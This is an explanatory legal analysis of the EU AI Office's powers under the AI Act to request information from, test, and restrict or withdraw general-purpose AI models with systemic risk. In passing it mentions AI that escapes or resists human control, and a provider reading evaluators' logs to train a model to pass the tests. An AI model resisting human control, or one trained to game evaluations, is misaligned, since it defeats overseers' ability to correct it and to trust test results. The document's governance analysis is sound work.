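# EU AI Office powers to restrict or withdraw general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

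## Which AI models does the EU treat as posing systemic risk, and who enforces the rules?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Chapter V sets rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and many other products. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce those rules through its AI Office. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office may now request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to correct failings or reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In serious cases, it may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

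Chapter V, which covers AI models, was a late addition to the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with applications of AI. Bertuzzi, in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, traces the change to the public launch of ChatGPT in 2022, after which EU policymakers decided to cover the underlying technology as well. The Act therefore has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model is a component, and becomes a system once someone adds further parts such as a user interface. The better-known rules on "high-risk" AI, in areas such as education and the justice system, apply to systems.

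### General-purpose models and their providers

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different downstream products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

That definition contains no number, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative criterion. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That is about the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside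 it, on a large body of data. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion but is not general-purpose, because it does only one narrow task. A model that misses the criterion can still count if it turns out to be general. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has stated that it will base its enforcement on them, which gives developers good reason to follow them.

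The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The company's location is irrelevant. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that this makes the Act matter in practice to American firms.

"Placing on the market" means first making a model available in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes offering it through a programming interface (API), a download, a cloud service or an app. Purely internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, concludes that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it is used only internally. Those who modify someone else's model become providers only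 if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

### High-impact capabilities and the compute threshold

Systemic risk, as defined in the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, is a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include cyberattacks, incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights and AI that escapes human control.

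The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk based on their capabilities, without anyone having to find such a risk in a particular model. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model is "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, according to Recital 111 in the Act's explanatory preamble, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reprints. Because capability is hard to measure and training compute is fairly easy to estimate, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

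The research organisation Epoch AI gives a standard formula for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

The six comes from about two operations per parameter when the model processes an example, and twice as many again when the training procedure works backwards to adjust the parameters. For a language model the examples are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Take a model with 400 billion parameters that goes once through 10 trillion tokens:

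6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 2.4 times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data comes to 4.2 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the parameters are active for each token, and the formula counts only those. If 40 billion of the 400 billion are active, the total drops to 2.4 × 10^24 and the presumption does not apply. The model could still count as posing systemic risk if it turns out to have high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it.

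The compute threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. Keeping this figure probably makes little difference to the few companies at the frontier, because any plausible revision would still cover their models. It matters more to companies with less advanced models, and to the AI Office, which has to supervise them all.

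### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The two-week period can start before training ends because, according to Recital 112, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance.

With the notification, the provider may argue that its model's specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated". A developer that can say only that it does not know whether its model poses such risks would seem to fail this test. The European Commission explains that contesting the classification does not delay the extra duties, which apply from the moment the model crosses the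 threshold. If the arguments succeed, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision.

If the Commission discovers a model with systemic risk that the provider did not report, it can designate the model itself. It can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, either on its own initiative or after a warning from independent experts. The provider of such a model can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and must give new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of all models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

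### A gap in scope: the case of ESM3

These rules apply only to *general-purpose* models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that this condition lets a dangerous kind of model escape the rules. ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. They divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. These ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers think such tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

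Their legal argument does not depend on that dispute. ESM3 works with protein sequences, structures and functions, not human language. The Act does not define "significant generality", so one could argue that performing many different tasks within protein biology is enough. Recital 98 even suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained at scale on a large amount of data, should count as general. But under the Guidelines a general-purpose model is expected to handle language, and their examples of models out of scope include one trained specifically to model physical systems. On that reading, ESM3 is not a general-purpose model and so cannot be classified as posing systemic risk, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences and another recital names lower barriers to weapons development as a concern.

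The training compute that Qureshi and colleagues give for the smallest version of ESM3, 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, appears to be wrong. This version has 1.4 billion parameters, and anyone can download it for research. With their count of 771 billion training tokens, Epoch AI's formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass through the data, so reaching the stated figure would take about 165 passes. The figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version, which would need a little over two. The small version, which worries them most, therefore probably falls below the 10^23 FLOP threshold and also fails the language requirement. This strengthens their conclusion that ESM3 falls outside the rules, but it weakens one of their proposed remedies, because deleting the language requirement from the Guidelines would not by itself bring the small version in.

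The quickest proposed remedy is for the Commission to read "generality" more broadly, accept ESM3 as a general-purpose model, and then designate it. This needs no new law, and the Guidelines allow it because they accept that a model can be general-purpose without meeting the criterion. A more durable fix would be to amend the Act to let the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk whether or not it is general-purpose, but that would require at least a full legislative procedure and could take years.

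### What providers must do

Under Article 53 of the AI Act (European Commission consolidated text), every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the AI Office. It must also give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, publish a summary of the content it used for training, and cooperate with the Commission and national authorities. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but only if the model does not pose systemic risk.

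For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
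- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty is very open-ended, because Article 55 sets no level of acceptable risk and no standard for how sure a provider must be that its mitigations work. Until a formal European standard exists, providers may use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show compliance. Those that do not follow the Code must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

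### Who enforces the rules

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but they cannot enforce Chapter V. Article 88 (activeMind.legal's copy) gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" that chapter and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The reason given in Recital 162 (European Commission's site) is to make the best use of centralised expertise. There is also a practical case for centralising enforcement, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and 27 national teams would be competing for them.

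The Commission holds the legal power to enforce the rules, while the AI Office carries out the monitoring, discussions and testing. The office is not a separate agency with its own powers. Article 3 provides that references in the Act to the AI Office mean the Commission.

Other bodies can prompt the Commission to act or advise it. A national market surveillance authority may ask it to use its powers when the authority's own work requires it, and companies that build on a model can complain about the model's provider. The AI Board brings together the member states, and the Commission used it to present them with a draft of the Guidelines. The Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts support the AI Office and can send it formal warnings about a model. Neither the Board nor the Panel can give orders to a provider. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Jean Carberry as chair of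 the Board and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair of the Panel.

### The timetable

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that first year, the AI Office received information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which are informal exchanges with providers about their practices. The office still regards these dialogues as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but may use its formal powers where they are not sufficient.

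Just before that date, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became applicable on 27 July 2026 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and preparations in the member states that were also late. Wilson Sonsini confirms that the amendment did not change the August 2026 powers over general-purpose models.

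Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. For models placed on the market since then, the obligations apply from the first day. Frontier developers replace their models so often that the later deadline covers few, if any, of the most capable models on sale in late 2026.

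## How can the AI Office get information about a model and test it?

### Technical compliance dialogues

The AI Office usually starts with a technical compliance dialogue with the provider. The Act does not mention these dialogues by name, but the monitoring clause in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* lets the office take the actions it needs to check that providers comply, including whether they follow codes of practice. The office does not have to meet a legal threshold to open a dialogue or include anything in particular in the invitation, and there is no specific fine for declining. A provider that refused to talk at all would still risk breaching its duty to cooperate under Article 53, and would give the Commission a good reason to use its formal powers. The European Commission announced that the office would continue the dialogues after August 2026 and "if anything, intensify"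 them.

A provider that describes its model too favorably in informal talks with the AI Office seems to risk less than one that does so in reply to a formal request. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it lists this in the same clause as refusals to answer a formal request. The natural reading is that the fines for such information apply only to replies to formal requests.

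The Act lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests information or access to a model. The Commission has five years to fine a provider for an infringement. An invitation to this dialogue restarts that period, as does a request for information or access. Even with restarts, the period normally ends after ten years.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request the documentation that a provider has to draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission does not have to suspect an infringement first. Because Article 55 obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, almost any question about the dangers of such a model is relevant to compliance.

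The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The provider or its EU representative must answer. Lawyers may reply on a provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete. The Act sets no standard deadline. A provider that needs longer must ask before the deadline and give reasons, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation.

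A provider that refuses, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine even if it was only negligent. But the Commission lacks some of the powers it has in competition cases. Articles 91 and 92 do not let it search a company's premises. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which build up for each day of delay, but it only lets the Commission impose fines.

Recent judgments on company mergers suggest that requests for information can be very broad. In June 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed challenges by the French media companies Vivendi and Lagardère to requests about whether Vivendi had taken control of Lagardère too early. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Procedural Themes In EU Merger Enforcement* (2026) reports that the request to Vivendi covered 15 named people, about 100 search terms and nearly four years of messages, including those on personal phones that the owner had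 used for work at least once. The court held that the Commission must state the purpose of its investigation but need not justify each search term. According to White & Case's *Personal devices, WhatsApp and Signal within reach*, the Commission also did not have to disclose what had made it suspicious, and the companies would have been excused from complying only if it was absolutely impossible.

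If the courts apply the same approach to the AI Act, the Commission could demand the chat messages in which a developer's engineers discussed a worrying test result. The courts seem likely to do so, because both laws let the Commission request the information necessary for its task. However, White & Case expect the judgments to influence investigations under several other EU laws but do not list the AI Act among them, and Vivendi has said it will appeal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advise companies to negotiate over the people, search terms or period covered, since the Commission is often willing to adjust these and outright refusal rarely succeeds.

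National law offers little protection either. The court rejected Lagardère's argument that French criminal law prevented it from handing over private messages. In another case, the company Nuctech claimed that producing documents would violate Chinese law. The court was unconvinced, although it was ruling only on interim measures. American and Chinese AI developers that rely on their home country's law would need much better evidence that it really conflicts with EU law.

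### Model evaluations

Documents show what a developer has found and chosen to record. To check this for itself, the AI Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to do so for two purposes:

- **To assess compliance**, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This seems to require a formal request first, so vague answers in an informal dialogue would not be enough.
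- **To investigate systemic risks at EU level**, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. This applies only to models with systemic risk, but it requires neither an alert nor an earlier request for information, and the provider need not be suspected of breaking any rule.

The power to investigate systemic risks is the more useful one when nobody, including the developer, knows how dangerous a model is. The Commission can test the model without first showing that the developer did anything wrong.

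In both cases the AI Office must consult the AI Board but does not need its approval. Before the Commission requests access to the model, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. In the request, the Commission must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and state the fines for failing to provide access.

The Act says little about what "access" means. It mentions APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the enforcement powers began to apply. In its comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit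 organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, welcomed the express mention of model weights and hosting infrastructure. The final regulation kept both. The Commission may ask for:

- an API, through which testers send the model prompts and receive answers, much as a customer would;
- the source code;
- the model weights, meaning the trained parameters, with which testers can run and modify a copy of the model themselves;
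- the infrastructure that hosts the model, which is relevant to the provider's cybersecurity duty;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with it;
- internal access, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The difference between the first item and the others matters because customers usually get a model that its developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests, often with additional filters around it. Testers who see only this version can find out whether they can get past the safeguards, but they learn much less about what the model could do for someone more skilled or for someone who stole the weights.

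The regulation also includes rules meant to stop providers from granting access that is useless in practice. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, because a slow connection could ruin a test that needs thousands of runs. Providers must not impose technical or other constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation. The Commission can also require them to stop logging what the testers do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. With those logs, a provider could read the test questions and train its model to pass.

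However, the access has to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. A developer might accept that the Commission needs an API to check whether a model explains how to make a pathogen, but object to handing over the weights for that purpose. The Commission would have a good reason to request the weights if it wanted to know what the model could do once someone had removed its safeguards.

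Even with complete access, the AI Office might not be able to determine whether a model is safe. Its testers would have roughly the same access as the developer's own staff, and if those staff could not settle the question after months of work, the office probably could not either. But it could find out whether the developer had described its uncertainty honestly and whether it had skipped tests that would have reduced that uncertainty.

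### Who carries out the tests

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the Scientific Panel. To judge their independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a provider, any earlier appointments to carry out evaluations, and any contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

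These are factors to weigh, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would have been simpler, but it might have excluded many of the people able to test frontier models, since AI companies often hire outside testers. The experts must also protect confidential information and have suitable security, which is essential if they handle the weights of a leading model.

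A provider can object to an expert, but it cannot easily use objections to delay the work. The Commission may end the appointment in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to keep information secure.

The AI Office also has its own scientific staff and advisers. The European Commission names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the office's Lead Scientific Adviser and says his subjects include model testing. The Commission's list of Scientific Panel members also includes an Alessandro Abate, probably the same person. If so, he advises the office and also sits on the panel that can send it formal warnings.

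### Qualified alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel was appointed on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Its strongest tool is the qualified alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets any member start preparing an alert at any time, without waiting for the AI Office to ask. Issuing it requires a simple majority of the Panel's members, currently at least 31 of 60.

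Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Panel can issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The Panel does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. The alert must describe the relevant facts, give the Panel's reasons and include a point of contact at the provider. A general warning that frontier models are poorly understood would not be enough, because the Panel must identify a particular model and, if it relies on the first ground, a particular risk.

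The Panel may find it harder to gather evidence than to persuade a majority of its members. If at least three members ask, the chair may arrange a hearing with stakeholders to collect evidence. The Panel's secretariat must then publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions. The Panel can also ask the Commission to send a provider a request for information. A rapporteur, a member appointed to lead a particular task, must make this request with the support of a third of the members, currently 20. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office can refuse if it disagrees. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the appointed contributors may see the provider's reply.

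A member can start work on an alert alone and without an appointment, but a request for a provider's documents requires an appointed rapporteur, and the regulation does not explain how the member would become one. Early alerts will therefore probably rely on published research, public incidents and what developers write about their own models.

The office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start when that information arrives. It then either closes the alert or, after informing the Board, requests information, evaluates the model or requests measures such as mitigations. A rapporteur and two contributors from the Panel advise the Commission on any measures. The Panel can force the office to decide whether to act, but cannot force it to investigate. The regulation requires the office to give reasons for rejecting the Panel's request for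 information, but not for closing an alert.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office can also investigate on its own initiative, and outsiders can give it reasons to do so. Downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on a model, have a right to complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the channel that the Commission opened for these complaints on 31 July 2026. Complaints may concern any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55. The company must identify itself, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, describe the facts and say which rules it believes the model's provider broke. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a firm whose product depends on a single model may still hesitate to accuse its supplier.

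Members of the public have no equivalent right. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* to report certain AI *systems*, but its instructions expressly exclude complaints about Articles 53 to 55. Suppose a university group discovers that a model gives effective help with cyberattacks. It can publish the result, write to the AI Office or contact a member of the Scientific Panel, but it cannot lodge a formal complaint about the model unless it also qualifies as a downstream provider. A group that released its own application built on the model could arguably qualify, because the Act's definition covers providers of any AI system that integrates a model and sets no minimum size.

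The AI Office can also get information from people inside AI companies through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which accepts anonymous reports in any EU language from anyone with a professional connection to a provider. The office can ask them further questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are. The tool launched in late November 2025, and its eligible users include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People who reported in the first months took a greater risk, because legal protection against retaliation would apply only from August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

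The whistleblower channel may be particularly valuable when a developer is unsure about its own model. The Commission has no power to search offices, so it depends largely on what a provider hands over, and it cannot easily ask for a memo it does not know exists. An employee can tell it which test was cancelled or which team objected to a release. The Commission can then ask the company a precise question in a formal request, and the company risks a fine if its answer is misleading.

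### Can a developer refuse to incriminate itself?

A company that answers such a request may be supplying evidence against itself. EU law gives it some protection, but less than a criminal suspect's right to silence. The leading case, from 1989, concerned a Commission investigation of the company Orkem for price-fixing. According to the summary in *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, the Court of Justice decided that a company must provide facts and documents even if they incriminate it. But the Commission may not compel answers that might amount to admitting an infringement, because the Commission must prove the infringement itself. The Court of Justice (1989) applied the same reasoning to the company Solvay on the same day.

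A later case shows more clearly which questions are allowed. In the Court of First Instance's *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), a German steel tube maker had refused to answer questions about meetings with its competitors. The court held that the company had to supply the dates, places and participants' names, along with any existing minutes and travel records. It did not have to describe the purpose of the meetings or the decisions taken there, since the Commission clearly suspected that the purpose was to fix prices. It also did not have to explain how certain agreements had influenced those decisions, because it would have had to assess conduct that might be illegal.

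Both judgments concern competition law, but they rest on the rights of defence, a general principle of EU law. They very probably apply to the AI Act, which also lets the Commission impose heavy fines.

Consider a developer that released a model without being able to tell whether it would resist human control. The Commission suspects that the developer did not assess this risk properly. Under these judgments, the likely results are as follows:

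| What the Commission asks | Must the developer answer? |
|---|---|
| Which tests did you run, when, and with what results? | Yes. These are facts, even if the answer is "none". |
| Please send the internal memos in which staff discussed what the tests could not rule out. | Yes. The documents already exist. |
| Which questions did your safety team record as unresolved before release? | Yes. This asks what happened, not whether it was lawful. |
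| How well do you now think you understand the model's behaviour? | Unclear. This asks for a new assessment, but the answer may not admit any infringement. |
| Was your risk assessment good enough to meet Article 55? | Probably not. The developer would have to judge its own compliance. |

The unclear case matters most here. The developer could argue that the court protected Mannesmannröhren-Werke from having to give its own assessment, and that it deserves the same protection. The Commission could reply that "we do not know" is not a confession, because Article 55 does not say how certain a provider has to be. To refuse, the developer would have to argue that its ignorance might amount to an infringement, which would be uncomfortable to tell a regulator. But it would only need to show that the answer *might* involve an admission, so the argument has some chance, especially if the Commission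 has already made its suspicions clear.

In practice the developer would gain little from winning this argument. Unlike members of a cartel, who have no duty to write down what their secret meetings are for, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their models and assess the risks, and the Commission can request the resulting documents. Much of what the developer might refuse to say in answer to new questions will therefore already be in those documents. The developer could object that the law forced it to write the evidence against itself, but this objection seems weak because the duty applies to every such provider before any investigation starts.

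The protection helps a developer even less against a model evaluation, because giving testers access to a model is not answering a question, and the model existed before the Commission asked for it. The protection also does not cover what a developer has already published voluntarily, for example in a report that accompanies a new model.

A developer that tries to avoid the problem by overstating its confidence takes a bigger risk, because internal messages could later show that its answer was misleading. Explaining the uncertainty is usually safer. The court in the steel-tube case pointed out that a company can still argue later that the facts it supplied do not mean what the Commission thinks they mean. For a developer whose tests were inconclusive, being able to make that argument is probably more useful than the right to stay silent.

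## When can the Commission have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled?

Once the Commission has learned enough about a model to be worried, it can ask the provider to change something. Article 93 of the Act gives it this power in a few lines, and much depends on what those lines leave out. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request providers to:

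- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- (c) restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it.

Restricting a model means limiting its supply in the EU, for example to certain customers. Withdrawing it means ending further supply, and recalling it also means taking back or disabling what the provider has already supplied.

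### Compliance and mitigation

Point (a) covers the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose model, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. It does not cover Article 55, which adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can therefore use point (a) to request missing documentation, but not a missing assessment of systemic risk.

Lawmakers may have left Article 55 out of point (a) on purpose. Mitigating systemic risk can be expensive, so requiring an evaluation first, as point (b) does, makes some sense. But Article 55 also covers incident reporting and cybersecurity. If a provider fails to report an incident, the obvious remedy is to tell it to report, and testing the model first would add nothing. The omission therefore seems at least as likely to be an oversight. Either way, a court would probably hesitate to read Article 55 into point (a), because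 a provider that ignores a request faces a fine and should be able to tell from the text what the Commission may request.

The Commission can still fine a provider for infringing Article 55 without requesting anything first. It could also argue that the duty to cooperate in Article 53 covers correcting a breach of Article 55, but that argument is weak because it would make the omission of Article 55 from Article 93(1)(a) almost meaningless.

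Under point (b), the Commission does not have to show an infringement, so even a provider that has done everything the Act requires may have to add safeguards. But the concern must come from an evaluation by the AI Office or its appointed experts. A worrying passage in the developer's own report or a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel could be a reason to start an evaluation, but neither would be enough by itself. The concern must be serious and supported by evidence, though it need not amount to proof that harm will occur.

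Suppose the AI Office's testers find that a chatbot gives working instructions for attacking a power grid to people with little training. The Commission could request stronger filters, closer monitoring of accounts, or identity checks for users who want help with cybersecurity. Identity checks would mitigate the risk but also restrict the model's supply, because only vetted customers could use its cyber skills.

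### What does a withdrawal require?

Point (c) has no condition of its own, so on a literal reading the Commission only has to show that restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model is necessary and appropriate. Point (b) supports this reading because it does have a condition, which shows that lawmakers wrote one where they wanted one. There is also a practical argument that the Commission may not be able to wait for the AI Office to consult the Board, obtain access and run its tests if criminals are already using a model to attack hospitals.

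The literal reading is strange, however, because the Commission would need a serious and substantiated concern to request a better filter but not to take the whole model off the market. Point (c) also applies to all general-purpose models, so the Commission could in theory withdraw a fairly harmless one because its provider was late with a summary of its training content. The word "necessary" rules out the worst of these results, because a measure has to be necessary for some purpose, and the only purposes Article 93 mentions are compliance and the mitigation of systemic risk.

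Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, treats Article 93 as a series of escalating measures. When the AI Office identifies non-compliance or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to comply, to mitigate the risk or, "in the most extreme case", to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Point (c) is then the heaviest remedy for the problems described in points (a) and (b). Christoph describes the Act this way without arguing for the reading, but it is the more sensible scheme. However, point (a) omits Article 55. If point (c) applied only on the grounds in points (a) and (b), the Commission could have a model withdrawn because its provider had no copyright policy, but not because its provider had never assessed the systemic risks, unless the AI Office had already evaluated the model. Avoiding that result requires treating any breach of Chapter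 V as a sufficient ground, which goes beyond the wording of point (a).

Withdrawal probably does not always require an evaluation and a serious concern. One could argue that it does, because withdrawal interferes with a business more than mitigation does. But a provider could then prevent withdrawal by refusing to let anyone test its model, and the Commission could only fine it for the refusal. Lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted that result.

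The choice between these readings matters most when the evidence comes from outside the AI Office. For example, a developer might release a model after a poor risk assessment, and outside researchers might publish alarming results before the AI Office has tested the model itself. On the literal reading, the Commission can request withdrawal if it can justify the step. On Christoph's reading, it can do so once it has established the breach. If an evaluation is always necessary, the Commission has to test the model first.

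No court has ruled on the question. The literal reading is probably right that point (c) does not formally require an evaluation, since lawmakers included that requirement only in point (b). But the principle of proportionality would still require the Commission to explain why a milder measure would not be enough, and for that it would need evidence about as strong as point (b) demands. It would therefore be sensible for the Commission to evaluate the model before requesting withdrawal whenever it had time. The precautionary principle, which allows EU authorities to act before the science is settled, might reduce the evidence it needs.

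### Is a "request" binding?

The word "request" ordinarily implies that the recipient can refuse, and some of the Act's wording suggests that providers can refuse a request under Article 93. Unlike Article 93, Articles 91 and 92 expressly oblige providers to comply ("shall supply", in Mishcon de Reya's copy of Article 91) and require each request to mention the possible fines.

Article 101 matters more than these differences because it lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, therefore counts point (c) as binding. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, from national laws to company policies, and found only seven with a binding requirement of any kind to stop an AI system or service. Point (c) was the only such provision that applied to a general-purpose model itself.

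The Digital Omnibus recently added Article 75c, on AI *systems*, which supports the same reading. In ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments*, the AI Office can "order" a company to take the necessary measures, and the same paragraph refers to steps the office may take "prior to requesting any measure". Lawmakers evidently used "order" and "request" for the same binding step.

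A provider could still argue that a request under Article 93 binds it only when the Commission adopts a formal decision. The argument would rest on a distinction in the Omnibus, which lets the AI Office ask for information about AI systems either by "simple request", which the company need not answer, or by decision, which it must obey (Future of Life Institute, *Article 75a*). The office also used the title "Simple request for information" for its first formal information requests to model providers, sent in August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such distinction, so the argument would probably fail. But the Commission can easily prevent the dispute by issuing any request for withdrawal as a reasoned decision, the form its implementing regulation already assumes for requests for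 access to a model.

More seriously, Article 93 gives the Commission no means of switching a model off. If a provider refuses a request to restrict, withdraw or recall its model, the Commission can fine it but cannot add a penalty for each further day of refusal. The Commission could presumably repeat the request and fine the provider again, but every fine requires its own preliminary findings and time for the provider to reply. A very profitable company could decide to pay the fines and keep selling the model, at least for a while.

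### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The office does not have to, so a provider cannot insist on one before being asked to withdraw its model.

During this dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to mitigate that risk. The Commission can then, by decision, make the commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by offering remedies, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

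This route avoids two obstacles in Article 93. The Commission can obtain mitigations without an evaluation that raises serious concern, and it can settle a suspected breach of Article 55 even though point (a) omits that Article. The provider helps write the measures and avoids a finding of infringement. A developer that is unsure about its model could make fairly specific commitments, such as offering the model's most autonomous features only to selected customers until outside testers have examined them, or switching those features off if a particular monitoring system fails.

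Commitments under Article 93 can only address systemic risk, so they cannot settle a dispute about copyright. The article also does not require the Commission to publish them. For commitments about AI systems, by contrast, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75d AI Act Safeguards and further specification* requires the AI Office to publish its decision, including the names of the parties and the main content. The Commission could choose to do the same for models. If it did not, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the provider was keeping its commitments.

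Article 101 does not list breaking a binding commitment among the grounds for a fine, which is a surprising weakness in the Act. The Commission could try to treat the commitment as "a measure requested under Article 93", but the provider offered it without being asked. The Commission could also argue that breaking the commitment infringes the Act itself, which would be easier if the same conduct also breached Article 55. Neither argument is certain to work.

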